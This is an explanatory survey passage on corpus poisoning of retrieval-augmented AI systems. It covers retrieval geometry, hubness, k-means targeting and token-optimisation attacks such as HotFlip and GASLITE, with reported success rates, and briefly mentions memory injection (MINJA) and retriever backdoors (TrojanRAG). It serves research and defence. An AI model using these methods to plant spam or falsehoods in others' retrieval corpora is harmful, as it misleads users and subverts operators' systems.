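# Spam and universal adversarial documents in retrieval-augmented AI systems

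## How retrieval systems work and how spam enters them

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents, called the corpus, and giving what they find to a language model, which writes the answer. The corpus may be a company's manuals, all of Wikipedia or the part of the web that a search engine has indexed. Operators like RAG because they can update a system by changing a document, whereas a language model on its own would need retraining.

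Anyone who can add to the corpus can plant an injected document, hoping that the system will retrieve it and repeat its contents in an answer. Some attackers design the document to be retrieved for a single question. A concept-specific document is meant to be retrieved for every question on one subject, such as a politician or a brand, and a universal document for questions on any subject. If a universal document works, it can put an advertisement or a falsehood into the answers given to many people who asked about something else.

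### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues named the technique in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), and their system is still a clear example of its parts. They split each article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 100-word chunks, about 21 million in all. A neural network called an encoder turned each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They stored the embeddings in an index built for fast lookup, which commercial products called vector databases now provide.

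The retriever, which scores chunks against a question, came from *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) by Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues. Its embeddings have 768 numbers each. Karpukhin and colleagues trained it on pairs of questions and passages, so that a question's embedding would be close to the embedding of the passage that answers it and far from those of passages that answer something else.

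Suppose someone asks such a system how to descale a kettle. An encoder turns the question into an embedding too, and the retriever returns the top-k, meaning the k passages whose embeddings score best against it. Lewis and colleagues used 5 or 10 passages in training; Karpukhin and colleagues gave 20 to 100 as the usual range. The system then joins the retrieved text to the question and hands both to the language model. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey of attacks and defences, put the whole process in two formulas, which in slightly plainer notation are:

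R(q, D) = the k documents Dᵢ in D with the highest σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ))

y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

Here q is the question, D the corpus, E the encoder, σ the similarity measure, F the language model, P the operator's standing instructions and y the answer. An attacker who adds documents changes only D. The rest of the system still works as its builders intended, which is one reason the attack may go unnoticed.

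The encoder computes passage embeddings before anyone asks a question. Methods that compare a question and a passage word by word can be more accurate, as Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledged, but running them over millions of passages for each question would take far too long. Each passage therefore has one fixed embedding for all questions. This helps spammers, who need to find a good position in the embedding space only once.

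Commercial systems add steps to this basic design. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, and spam enters in the first two. The stages are (1) outside sources, (2) ingestion and indexing, (3) retrieval and reranking (in which a slower model re-sorts the best candidates), (4) assembly of the text given to the language model, (5) generation, and (6) delivery of the answer and any later repairs.

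### Dot product and cosine similarity

Most retrievers measure similarity with either the dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies two vectors number by number and adds the results, so for q = (q₁, q₂) and p = (p₁, p₂) it is q₁p₁ + q₂p₂. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the product of the vectors' lengths, where the length of p is √(p₁² + p₂²). The result depends only on the angle between the vectors, and is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

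Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers with no readable meaning. In this example, an embedding has only two numbers. The first measures how much a text is about kettles, and the second measures how much it is about cleaning. The question about descaling a kettle has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1. The corpus contains three passages.

| Passage | Embedding | Length | Dot product with the question | Cosine similarity |
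|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide to descaling kettles | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Price list for kettles | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Advertisement for oven cleaner | (0, 3) | 3 | 0 + 1.80 = 1.80 | 1.80 ÷ 3 = 0.60 |

With k = 1, cosine similarity returns the guide, while the dot product returns the advertisement, which has nothing to do with kettles, only because its vector is longer. The two measures agree when all vectors have length 1, and some embedding models scale their output to that length. Others don't, and the choice of measure then seems to affect how vulnerable a retriever is. In *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2025) attacked nine retrievers and found those using the dot product more vulnerable than those using cosine similarity.

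### Keyword search and the first search spam

Older search engines match words. The standard formula is BM25, which grew out of work at City University in London in the 1980s and 1990s and remains in wide use. It gives a document a score for each word w of the query and adds the scores up:

IDF(w) × f ÷ (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

In this formula, f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length, and A is the average document length in the corpus. IDF(w) is a weight that is high for rare words and low for common ones. The operator sets k₁, usually to around 1.2 to 2, and b, usually to around 0.5 to 0.8. A document that contains none of the query's words scores zero. Each repetition of a word adds less to the score than the one before. In a document of average length, with k₁ at 1.2, one occurrence gives 45% of the word's maximum contribution, ten give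 89%, and a hundred give 99%.

Keyword search misses paraphrases. Karpukhin and colleagues gave the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which is answered in a passage about the actor who played the "villain" Sauron. In their tests, the embedding retriever found an answering passage in the top 20 for 78.4% of questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, compared with 59.1% for the keyword method BM25. BM25 did better on another set, SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because the people who wrote those questions could see the passage and reused its words. These 2020 figures don't indicate present accuracy, but they show why operators often run both kinds of search and combine the scores.

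Embedding and keyword retrievers also differ in how easily one document can match every query. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that did well against embedding retrievers but failed against BM25, a keyword method. For BM25, the optimiser produced passages that each repeated a single word, such as "what" fifty times, and fifty of these passages had a success rate of 0%. This result applies only to universal documents. Someone who wants a document to appear in searches on one subject only needs to use the words of that subject, and this has long worked against keyword search.

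In the mid-1990s, site owners were already loading pages with hundreds of irrelevant terms, a practice that became known as keyword stuffing. A *Boston Herald* article of May 1996 contains the earliest known use of the word "spamdexing" for it. Site owners often combined it with hidden text, setting the words in the same colour as the background so that search engines indexed them but visitors couldn't see them. Ranking by links was harder to manipulate because a page needed links from other sites. Spammers then built link farms, networks of sites that exist to link to one another, and posted links in blog comments and on open wikis. In response, Google proposed the "nofollow" tag, which lets a site mark links that should not count towards ranking.

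Another trick is cloaking, in which a site detects the search engine's crawler and serves it a different page from the one people see. Large companies also used tricks of this sort. In 2006 Google removed BMW's German site from its search results for using doorway pages, which are thin pages written to rank for a search term and then send the visitor elsewhere. By 2000 Andrei Broder of the search engine AltaVista had named the study of the contest between spammers and search engines "adversarial information retrieval". Google's Panda update of 2011 badly hurt link farms. These measures made most of the cheap methods unprofitable, but none of them ended search spam.

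### One answer instead of a list of links

The reader of a search results page sees titles and addresses, skips results that look like junk, and decides which sources to believe. A RAG system takes over this step. The language model receives all k retrieved passages at once and may combine them. When the system of Lewis and colleagues generated a quiz clue about Hemingway, it drew on one retrieved document for the title *The Sun Also Rises* and another for *A Farewell to Arms*. A reader can't tell from the finished text which parts came from which document. Many systems list their sources, which helps readers who open them.

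Spam can rank lower in a RAG system than on a search results page and still have an effect. A bad page in eighth place on a results page did little harm if most people stopped at the third. In a RAG system that retrieves ten passages (k = 10), the eighth passage goes into the model's input along with the first. The page also doesn't have to look respectable, because people may never visit it. However, the model may still ignore or contradict a retrieved passage. Influencing these answers is already a trade, called generative engine optimization (GEO), and its methods range from ordinary good writing to outright spam.

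Older defences against search spam protect some retrieval systems more than others. A system that relies on a major web search engine benefits from that engine's spam filters and link counts. A company's index of its own files has no links to count and often ranks documents by text similarity alone.

### Who can write to the corpus

In a private corpus, the operator chooses the sources, and a new document has no effect until the software has indexed it. With live web search, the system sends a query to a search engine and works from the pages it returns, so the corpus is the web and anyone with a website can add to it. A document is harder to get into a private corpus, but once there it may have fewer competitors and face less suspicion than on the open web.

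The line between private and public is blurrier than it sounds, because private corpora take in a lot of outside text. *DenialRAG* (2026) counts enterprise wikis, shared documentation and third-party imports among the private entrances, next to the public ones of Wikipedia edits and indexed web pages. Ben-Tov and Sharif add Reddit comments, open-source documentation and customer-service records. Put together with the obvious commercial cases, the routes look like this:

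- public web pages, which anyone can publish and which crawlers then collect
- wikis, where the attacker edits a page that others already trust
- forum posts, comments and reviews (user-generated content), which appear under the address of a well-known site
- product listings, where the seller writes the text that a shop's assistant will search
- shared company files, open to employees, contractors and sometimes suppliers
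- support tickets, if the company indexes old tickets to help answer new ones, since then every customer who writes in has also written to the corpus

Some AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, keep records of past work and search them later. Tran and colleagues describe an attack called MINJA, in which an ordinary user gets malicious records into an agent's memory just by sending it queries. The user needs no direct write access to the memory because the agent writes the records itself.

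The search software doesn't keep spam out. Lewis and Karpukhin both used FAISS, an open-source library for vector search, and *TriShieldRAG* (2026) points out that such a library does not record who owns a document or who had permission to add it. The surrounding system has to handle permissions, and an attacker who is allowed to edit a shared wiki will pass that check.

Laboratory studies tend to assume that the attacker can add documents, so a high success rate shows what happens once a document is added, not how often attackers could use these routes in practice. *ToxicRAG* (2026), for example, allows its attacker one added document for each target question and explicitly leaves open whether any particular deployment would permit this.

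Researchers call all this corpus poisoning, because the attacker adds documents without changing the retriever or the language model. In training-data poisoning, the attacker instead contaminates the text from which a model learns. This takes effect only after someone trains a model on that text, and deleting the text afterwards does not repair the model, because the damage is spread over millions of parameters that nobody can read. A poisoned corpus takes effect as soon as the system indexes the new document. It is also easier to clean, at least in principle, because the operator can find the document, read it and delete it. Other attacks fall between these two and target the retriever's own training. In TrojanRAG, a method covered by Tran and colleagues, the attacker trains a retriever to fetch the attacker's documents whenever a query contains a certain trigger, which requires far more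 access than editing a wiki.

### What the attacker has to decide

An attacker who can get documents into the system still has to choose which questions to target. Ben-Tov and Sharif distinguish three cases by how much he knows about those questions. If he "knows all", he has the exact wording of the target questions, often just one, and can write a document for each. If he "knows what", he has a sample of questions about a subject such as Harry Potter and wants his documents to appear for questions about it that he hasn't seen. If he "knows (almost) nothing", he has only a general sample of what people ask and wants his documents to appear for questions on any subject. Ben-Tov and Sharif consider the one-subject case closest to ordinary search spam, since a promoter usually wants to reach a particular audience. Even the last case has some chance of success, because embedding search tends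 to produce hubs, items that come up for unusually many queries even without tampering.

Far more research covers attacks on queries or private records that the attacker did not know beforehand than defences against them. Xu and colleagues sorted 135 papers and found that 31 of the 64 papers on attacks covered this case, compared with only 2 of the 56 on defences. They also counted 42 papers on attacks that poison the document store, but only 4 on defences that act at that point. The exact numbers deserve some caution because the team used expert judgement to choose its papers from 552 eligible ones, but that selection alone is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

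Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, he has the retriever's internal parameters and can calculate how each change of wording moves his document's embedding. In a black-box attack, he works without those parameters. Tran and colleagues let the black-box attacker send queries and see the results, while the one in *TriShieldRAG* has only the target question and permission to write. In between are cases such as an attacker who optimises his text against a similar retriever of his own and hopes it will also work on the target system.

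Ben-Tov and Sharif defend the assumption of white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the retriever's parameters, by pointing out that many retrievers are free to download. One small model, MiniLM-L6, had more than 300 million downloads by February 2025, and search products such as Meilisearch use open-source retrievers. An attacker who can find out or guess which of these models a service runs can download its parameters. The assumption is much less plausible for a service with a proprietary retriever, and white-box results are better read there as a worst case. In both settings, the attacker normally can't read the rest of the corpus or delete from it.

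A "black-box" attacker can still know a good deal. The attacker in *ToxicRAG* has no information about the victim's retriever or language model, but knows the exact wording of the target questions and has a separate language model for writing documents. Someone spamming the general public doesn't have a list of the questions people will ask.

Attackers have different aims. Some want answers to recommend their product or send people to their site. Others want answers to assert something untrue, such as a false claim about a person, a medicine or an election. Others want the system to stop being useful, and some published attacks plant text that makes the language model refuse to answer legitimate questions. The aim affects how hard the attack is. A saboteur's document may only need to push better ones out of the top-k, but an advertiser needs the answer to carry his message, so his document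 must contain a readable message. Ben-Tov and Sharif therefore require an injected document to be visible in the results and to convey the content the attacker chose.

### Two ways to count success

The retrieval rate is the share of queries for which at least one injected document appears in the top k results. Zhong and colleagues call it the top-k attack success rate, and Ben-Tov and Sharif call it appeared@k. The rate should be reported with k because the same document will look more successful when more results are counted. Zhong and colleagues counted the top 20, and Ben-Tov and Sharif usually counted the top 10. The rate also depends on the queries used. For the broad attacks, both teams built their documents from one set of queries and measured the rate on another, which is the only fair way to test a document meant to match queries its author has never seen.

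The answer rate is the share of queries whose final answer contains the attacker's content. Confusingly, many benchmarks call this the attack success rate as well. If an injected document reaches the top-k for 40% of queries, and the language model uses its content in the answer in half of those cases, the answer rate is 20%. A paper measures only one of these two steps if it reports only retrieval or starts with the malicious text already in the model's context.

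Language models can also answer from what they learned in training. Lewis and colleagues found that their system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions from Natural Questions for which no retrieved document contained the correct answer. A model can presumably produce a false answer from its training in the same way, so a proper test also measures the answer rate on the same questions before anyone adds an adversarial document.

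## Why one document can match thousands of queries

Hubs are items that come up for unusually many queries. They had already caused trouble in music, speech and fingerprint systems when *Hubs in Space* (Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović, 2010) traced them to the geometry of spaces with many dimensions and called the effect hubness. An attacker who builds a universal document is trying to make a much stronger hub than chance would produce.

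### Natural hubs

Radovanović and colleagues measured hubness with a count, Nₖ(x), the number of other points that have x among their k nearest neighbours. In a retrieval system the queries and the documents are separate collections, so the count runs over queries, as it does in *NeighborRetr* (2025), a paper on matching text with video:

Nₖ(x) = the number of queries that have item x in their top-k

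A document's retrieval rate is the number of queries that return it in their top k results, divided by the total number of queries. Each query returns exactly k documents, so the counts for all documents in a corpus add up to k times the number of queries. When a hub, a document that many queries return, takes an extra place, another document loses one, and many documents may never be retrieved.

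In one experiment, Radovanović and colleagues scattered 10,000 points at random, with each coordinate between 0 and 1, and counted how many other points had each point among their 5 nearest neighbours. The average count is always 5. In 3 dimensions the counts stayed fairly close to 5, about as they would by chance, but in 100 dimensions a few points had counts above 100. Skewness is 0 for a symmetrical distribution and rises when a few values lie far above the rest. The skewness of the counts was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100. Across 50 real data sets, skewness had a correlation of 0.62 with the number of dimensions and 0.80 with an estimate of the number of intrinsic dimensions, meaning those in which the data vary independently. An embedding whose 768 numbers tend to move together will therefore produce weaker hubs than one whose numbers vary independently.

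Hubs form near the centre of the data. In many dimensions, nearly all points lie at about the same distance from the mean, but a few are slightly closer. A point near the mean is closer on average to all the others in any number of dimensions. Radovanović and colleagues proved, for normally distributed data, that this advantage eventually grows as dimensions are added. In their random data, the correlation between how often a point appeared among other points' nearest neighbours and its distance from the mean went from −0.02 in 3 dimensions to −0.87 in 100. Real data usually form clusters, and hubs tend to lie near the cluster centres.

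Hubs form only when the data have a centre, as the embeddings of real text and images usually do. They disappeared with normally distributed data and cosine distance, because such data point evenly in all directions from the origin and no direction is more central than another. Earlier mathematical work had also found no hubness on a torus, which looks the same from every point. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) therefore overstates the effect's generality by calling it independent of any specific distribution, though its own measurements also show the counts becoming more unequal as dimensions increase.

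Measurements on real collections differ a good deal. *HypRAG* (2026) ran 6,980 queries against 100,000 passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web passages and real search queries, and retrieved ten passages per query. With one encoder design, 97.45% of the passages were never retrieved. At least 30% would have been left out in any case, because the queries had only 69,800 result places to fill, but about 2,550 passages filled them all, an average of 27 each. The paper was promoting a different design, and this looks like an extreme case. In *When Global Gating Is Enough*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) took the most frequently retrieved 1% of documents from a corpus of 100,000, mostly on finance and medicine, and tested them against 5,571 vectors, most of them real queries. The median document in this group reached the top 10 for 0.11% of the vectors, or about six, and a document at the group's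 99th percentile did so for 0.29%, or about sixteen.

Those hubs are retrieved many times more often than the average document, but still for too few queries to be useful for advertising. An attacker can design a hub that matches far more. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tested an image collection where the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102 of 25,000 queries, while one adversarial hub ranked first for more than 21,000.

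### The condition for retrieval

For each query q, let τ(q) be the similarity of the result that currently stands in k-th place. A new document p enters the top-k when

similarity(q, p) > τ(q)

An injected document's retrieval rate is the share of queries for which this inequality holds. Ben-Tov and Sharif start their analysis of the attack from it, and Pathak and Sharma use it to screen new documents.

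In the kettle example, an injected document needs a cosine similarity above 0.96 to be retrieved if k = 1, but only above 0.80 if k = 2. It doesn't have to answer the question or even concern kettles. The threshold depends on the rest of the corpus, so it is high for a question that many passages answer well and low for one that the corpus hardly covers. This is one reason the same document can work against one company's index but not another's.

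### The best position for one document

Ideally, the attacker would choose the document that beats the most thresholds, but he normally can't read the corpus, so he doesn't know what the thresholds are. The number of thresholds beaten is also hard to optimise directly, because most small changes to a document leave that number the same and so give an optimiser no indication of which changes help.

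Ben-Tov and Sharif replace this number with the sum of the document's similarities to a sample of queries. For N queries, the sum simplifies:

q₁·p + q₂·p + … + q_N·p = N × (m·p), where m = (q₁ + q₂ + … + q_N) ÷ N

Here m is the mean of the query embeddings, also called their centroid. Among all vectors p of length 1, the one that points in the same direction as m gives the largest sum of similarities to the queries. The attacker can therefore look for a text or image whose embedding points towards m, rather than target each query separately. A high average similarity does not guarantee that the document beats any particular threshold, but Ben-Tov and Sharif tracked both average similarity and success at beating the thresholds while they optimised passages, and found that the two rose together.

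How similar the queries are to their own centre depends on how similar they are to one another. Suppose that all the query vectors have length 1 and that two different queries have an average cosine of r. Multiplying m by itself gives N² products of pairs. In N of them a query meets itself, which gives 1, and the other N(N − 1) average r. So

|m|² = (N + N(N − 1)r) ÷ N² = r + (1 − r)/N

The average cosine between the queries and the direction of m is (m·m) ÷ |m|, which equals |m|. Hence:

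average cosine with the centre = √(r + (1 − r)/N)

For a large number of queries, the average similarity to their common centre is close to √r, where r is their average similarity to one another. Because r is normally between 0 and 1, √r is larger than r, so queries are on average more similar to the centre than to one another. If r is 0.25, for example, the average similarity to the centre is about 0.50.

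The formula roughly matches measurements that Zhang and colleagues made on ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and sound in the same space. Two random texts had an average cosine of 0.219. From that, the formula predicts an average cosine of about 0.47 between texts and their centre, and they measured 0.454. The small difference could arise if the two averages came from different samples.

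By the same reasoning, a typical query makes a poor target because its average cosine with the other queries is only about r, far below the mean's √r. Zhang and colleagues also aimed images at the medoid, the query in their sample most similar to the others. Those images ranked first for 11.8% of queries, compared with 85.1% for images aimed at the mean.

An attacker has only a sample of queries, and the formula gives too high an average for queries outside that sample. For new queries of the same kind, the expected average is roughly r ÷ √(r + (1 − r)/N). With r at 0.219, this gives 0.40 for a centre calculated from 10 queries, 0.46 for 100, and 0.47 for an unlimited number. Sampling more than 100 queries would therefore hardly help, and Zhang and colleagues found that success levelled off at about that number.

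An average similarity of 0.45 is enough to rank first in ImageBind because the correct answers score even lower. Images have an average cosine of only 0.311 with their correct captions. Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images that averaged 0.392 with the queries. These did not quite reach the centre, but on average they were closer to a query than the correct image was. ImageBind places texts and images in separate regions, so a random image and a random text have an average cosine of 0.014, and even good matches across the two regions are weak. When the queries were also images, the similarity needed to rank first was higher, and adversarial images seldom reached it.

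### Why one subject is easier than all subjects

In text search, queries and documents are both text, and a good passage can score high. This makes it much harder for a universal document to rank high than for a concept-specific one.

Suppose the public asks equally often about forty subjects, one of which is kettles. Two queries on the same subject have an average cosine similarity of 0.60, and two on different subjects 0.20, so the average over all pairs is 0.21. Suppose also that the tenth result for every query has a similarity of 0.70, and that an attacker has many sample queries and can place each document exactly at the centre he chose.

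| Document aimed at | Average cosine between the target queries (r) | Average cosine with the document (√r) | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forty subjects | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.70 | Falls short |
| Kettles only | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.70 | Enters the top 10 |

Even with the best possible embedding for its purpose, the universal document falls below the threshold, because the average direction of forty subjects is only somewhat similar to each of them. The kettle document exceeds the threshold for kettle queries because those queries lie close together. Its average cosine with queries on other subjects is about 0.26, so people asking about mortgages are unlikely to see it.

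With many queries, √r exceeds the threshold τ only if r exceeds τ², so for a threshold of 0.70, the target queries need an average cosine above 0.49 with one another. Thresholds vary from query to query, so a universal document may match a few queries that the corpus answers poorly, and a concept-specific one may miss some in its own subject. Thresholds will also be higher for a subject that the corpus covers well. Real documents don't reach the exact centre either, particularly when they have to carry a readable message. Still, the results on text are consistent with the geometry. When Ben-Tov and Sharif aimed one passage at all subjects, it reached the top 10 for practically none of the new queries, while ten passages on a single subject reached it for more than half on six of nine retrievers.

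Here, a "subject" means a set of queries with similar embeddings, even if they share no words. Zhang and colleagues found that images aimed at a cluster of captions, such as those about outdoor adventures, did better than images aimed at all captions containing a given word. "Mountain climbing" and "camping" can have similar embeddings, whereas captions that share the word "car" may describe very different scenes.

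### One document for each group of queries

An attacker who can add several documents doesn't have to aim them all at the same centre. He can divide his sample queries into groups and make one document for each. The usual tool is k-means, a standard clustering method. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns every query to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. (The k in its name is the number of groups and has nothing to do with top-k.)

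K-means suits the attack because of a simple identity. For two vectors a and b of length 1, the squared distance between them is

|a − b|² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b)

K-means groups queries so that squared distances within each group are small, which for unit vectors means high cosines. Each group therefore has a higher r than the whole set, and a document at its centre has a higher average similarity to its target queries. In the example with forty subjects, one document per subject would average a similarity of 0.77 with that subject's queries, and the forty documents together would cover everything that one universal document missed.

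An attacker with too few documents may achieve very little. If he has four and assigns ten subjects to each, r within a group is 0.24 and the average similarity is 0.49, still far below 0.70. He would do better to target only four of the forty subjects, which would cover a tenth of all queries. K-means can't produce this plan because it assigns every query to a group.

Finding the best set of documents is a version of the set-cover problem, in which one tries to cover a list of items with a limited number of overlapping sets. Here, each possible document covers the queries whose thresholds it beats. Ben-Tov and Sharif proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. They compared k-means with other clustering methods and with a greedy method that repeatedly picks the candidate that beats the most remaining thresholds. K-means was best overall,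 but for some retrievers the greedy method did slightly better when the attacker had few documents, by about half a percentage point for the small model MiniLM. The greedy method probably gained from being able to skip difficult queries, but it needs the thresholds, which an outsider can't normally see.

### Embeddings in a narrow cone

Many encoders produce embeddings that lie in a narrow cone, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts have somewhat similar embeddings. If embeddings were spread evenly in all directions, two unrelated texts would have an average cosine of zero, and with 768 dimensions, individual pairs would typically differ from zero by only about 0.04. The value of r would also be close to zero, and a large set of queries would have no useful centre.

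Encoders differ widely in how high they score unrelated texts. When Ben-Tov and Sharif compared arbitrary toxic statements with search queries, the average cosine was 0.016 in MiniLM and 0.685 in another encoder, E5. None of the statements reached the top 10 in either encoder, even though 0.685 would be an excellent score in MiniLM. A narrow cone also raises the scores of legitimate passages, so a high r doesn't help if the thresholds rise just as much.

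Even so, E5 was consistently more vulnerable than MiniLM, and Ben-Tov and Sharif found that attacks generally did better on more anisotropic encoders. They suggest this is because queries spread over a wider region need more documents to cover them. This is plausible, but it rests on a correlation across a handful of encoders that also differ in other ways, and they leave the cause open.

Anisotropy also makes the distinction between universal and concept-specific documents less clear. Pathak and Sharma calculated the centre of the queries on each topic and compared it with the centre of all queries. The average cosine between them was 0.47 in MiniLM and about 0.85 or more in four other encoders, reaching 0.96 in a large version of E5. When the centres are this closely aligned, moving a document towards one topic also moves it towards most of the others.

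Pathak and Sharma tested how far an attacker could confine a document to one topic by optimising vectors to match queries on that topic and penalising matches elsewhere. They worked directly with embeddings, without having to find a text for each one, in an encoder where the alignment was 0.86. With no penalty, the vectors came up for 93% of queries on the target topic and 21% of all queries. A moderate penalty cut these figures to 59% and 6.6%, and a stronger one to 25% and 1.1%. When the vectors almost never came up for other topics, they came up for only 7% of queries on the target topic. In such a space, an attacker who wants a document to appear less often outside its topic has to accept that it will also appear less often within it. Pathak and Sharma found an exception in a small, isolated collection of questions about COVID-19, where a document could come up often on its own topic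 and almost never elsewhere.

### Longer vectors under the dot product

Under the dot product, length can make up for a poor direction, as it did for the oven-cleaner advertisement in the kettle example. Doubling the length of a document's vector doubles its score. In the forty-subject example, the universal document had an average cosine of 0.46 and needed 0.70. If the ordinary documents have length 1 and the retriever uses the dot product, a universal document of length 1.6 scores 0.73 on average and is retrieved without a better direction. Extra length makes a negative score more negative, so it helps most when nearly all queries lie on the same side of the space, as they do in a narrow cone.

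In principle, a long enough vector pointing towards the mean would rank first for every query with which it has a positive cosine. But the attacker has to find a text that the encoder turns into such a vector, and some encoders allow much longer vectors than others. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested documents aimed at a single known query. In Contriever, an encoder used in many earlier studies, documents that simply included the query had an average dot product of 1.41 with it, while optimised documents reached 3.45 and had unusually long vectors. In ANCE, whose final step rescales its output, the average rose only from 698 for arbitrary statements to 719 for optimised documents, though this was still enough to rank the optimised ones first. Across the dot-product encoders, attacks worked better where the injected vectors were longer. Ben-Tov and Sharif could not determine which features of an encoder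 allow or prevent such long vectors.

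## Text passages optimised to match many queries

An attacker can calculate the centre of a group of query embeddings in seconds. To post something on a forum or wiki that matches those queries, the attacker must then find a text whose embedding lies near that centre, which is harder than finding a suitable image.

### Replacing one word at a time

An optimiser can't adjust text in small steps as it can an image. With an image, it can make a pixel slightly brighter and continue in that direction if the similarity to the target rises. But an encoder reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the optimiser has to change whole tokens. It also can't try every possible passage. BERT, the language model behind many retrievers, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which allows about 10²²⁴ different passages of 50 tokens.

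HotFlip, which Ebrahimi and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a way to fool text classifiers, uses the gradient to decide which jumps are worth trying. The encoder first turns each token into a vector of its own. The gradient g at one position in the passage lists how much the similarity would change if each number in that token's vector rose slightly. Replacing an old token with a new one therefore changes the similarity by roughly

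(e_new − e_old) · g

where e_old and e_new are the two tokens' vectors. Suppose these vectors have only two numbers, the gradient is (0.02, −0.01), and the present token lies at (1, 1). A token at (4, 2) should raise the similarity by 0.06 − 0.01 = 0.05, and one at (2, 5) should lower it by 0.02. The attacker can make this estimate for all 30,000 tokens with a single multiplication, without running the encoder again.

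The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so Zhong and colleagues used it only to shortlist replacements. Their search starts from a random passage in the corpus. At each step, it picks a random position, shortlists the 100 tokens with the best estimates, runs the encoder on each of the 100 resulting passages, and keeps the one most similar to a batch of sample queries. They ran 5,000 steps for each passage, which comes to half a million candidates. To produce several passages, they grouped the sample queries with k-means and ran the search once per group.

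The optimised passages are mostly gibberish. One built for questions about basketball contained "rookie" and "bulls" among dozens of unrelated words and fragments. The starting text hardly matters. When the search began with blank tokens instead of a real passage, the retrieval rate of ten passages fell only from 98.1% to 95.8%. On one retriever, fifty passages of 10 tokens reached 63.5% of queries, and fifty of 20 tokens reached 81.6%. Passages longer than 20 tokens did no better.

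### The first results and a rerun

Zhong and colleagues attacked five retrievers on two collections, the 2.7 million Wikipedia passages that accompany Natural Questions and the 8.8 million web passages of MS MARCO. Contriever, which learns from raw text without question-answer pairs, was the most vulnerable. A single optimised passage reached its top 20 results for 84.2% of the test questions in Natural Questions. For the other four retrievers, the figure was between 0 and 1%. Those four were ANCE, Contriever-ms (Contriever trained further on MS MARCO), and two versions of DPR, the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues, one trained on a single data set and the other on several.

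Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the published code. They used five random starting points for the tests with one and ten passages, and a single starting point for the test with fifty. The table gives retrieval rates on Natural Questions, with the original figure first and the rerun second.

| Retriever | 1 passage | 10 passages | 50 passages |
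|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% / 80.1% | 98.1% / 97.2% | 99.4% / 99.2% |
| Contriever-ms | 0.5% / 48.4% | 52.5% / 84.0% | 80.9% / 96.0% |
| DPR, one data set | 0.0% / 0.0% | 3.8% / 1.3% | 18.8% / 7.0% |
| DPR, several data sets | 0.0% / 0.0% | 10.6% / 7.0% | 28.3% / 24.4% |
| ANCE | 1.0% / 1.0% | 14.7% / 14.3% | 34.3% / 34.5% |

Most of the figures agree reasonably well. The large exception is Contriever-ms, where one passage reached 0.5% of questions originally and 48.4% in the rerun. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas suspected a typing error and wrote to the original team, but had received no reply when they published. One mistyped number can't fully explain the difference, because the original figures for this retriever are also much lower with ten and fifty passages. The gap is wider on MS MARCO, where the figure for fifty passages was 34.9% originally and 95.3% in the rerun. If the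 rerun is right, a single universal passage works on both versions of Contriever and fails on the other three retrievers.

Adding more passages makes the attack more effective against every retriever tested. When Zhong and colleagues added 500 passages, less than 0.02% of the Wikipedia collection, every retriever returned at least one of them for at least half of the test questions. But each passage targets one group of similar questions, so the set is more like 500 concept-specific documents than one universal document.

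The Contriever passages also worked on collections they were not designed for. When fifty passages built from Natural Questions were inserted, at least one was retrieved for 94.1% of queries in a financial collection, 76.1% in a collection of scientific papers and 69.6% in one of debating arguments. Most of the affected queries on the scientific papers matched passages built for other kinds of question. When Zhong and colleagues inserted only the passage built for the training question most similar to each query, the retrieval rate on that collection dropped from 76.1% to 25.2%.

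Zhong and colleagues also tested passages that carried a readable message, using Contriever. Each passage opened with a fixed conspiracy claim about the government and aircraft trails, and they optimised only the words after it. The retrieval rate on Natural Questions fell from 84.2% to 11.7% for one passage and from 98.1% to 59.6% for ten. They concluded that users would see the message after two or three queries. This is true of the ten passages, but a single passage would appear about once in nine queries, and Contriever was the easiest of the five retrievers to attack.

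### GASLITE and its three attackers

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how bad the problem could get with a stronger optimiser and a wider range of retrievers. Their attack, GASLITE, follows HotFlip's basic scheme but replaces several tokens in each round. It also averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the passage, so the estimate depends less on one exact wording.

GASLITE also discards any candidate whose tokens would change when written out as text and read back by the encoder, a problem that weakened earlier attacks. For example, an optimiser might put the tokens "key" and "board" side by side, but the encoder may read "keyboard" as one token with a different vector. This matters because a real attacker submits text. In tests, removing one of these three features reduced success by 5 to 16%.

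Ben-Tov and Sharif tested their three kinds of attacker against nine retrievers, five using cosine similarity and four using the dot product, on the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. Each injected passage opened with a fixed message, usually a toxic or negative statement, followed by 100 optimised tokens.

| What the attacker knows | Passages added | Test queries | Queries with an injected passage in the top 10 |
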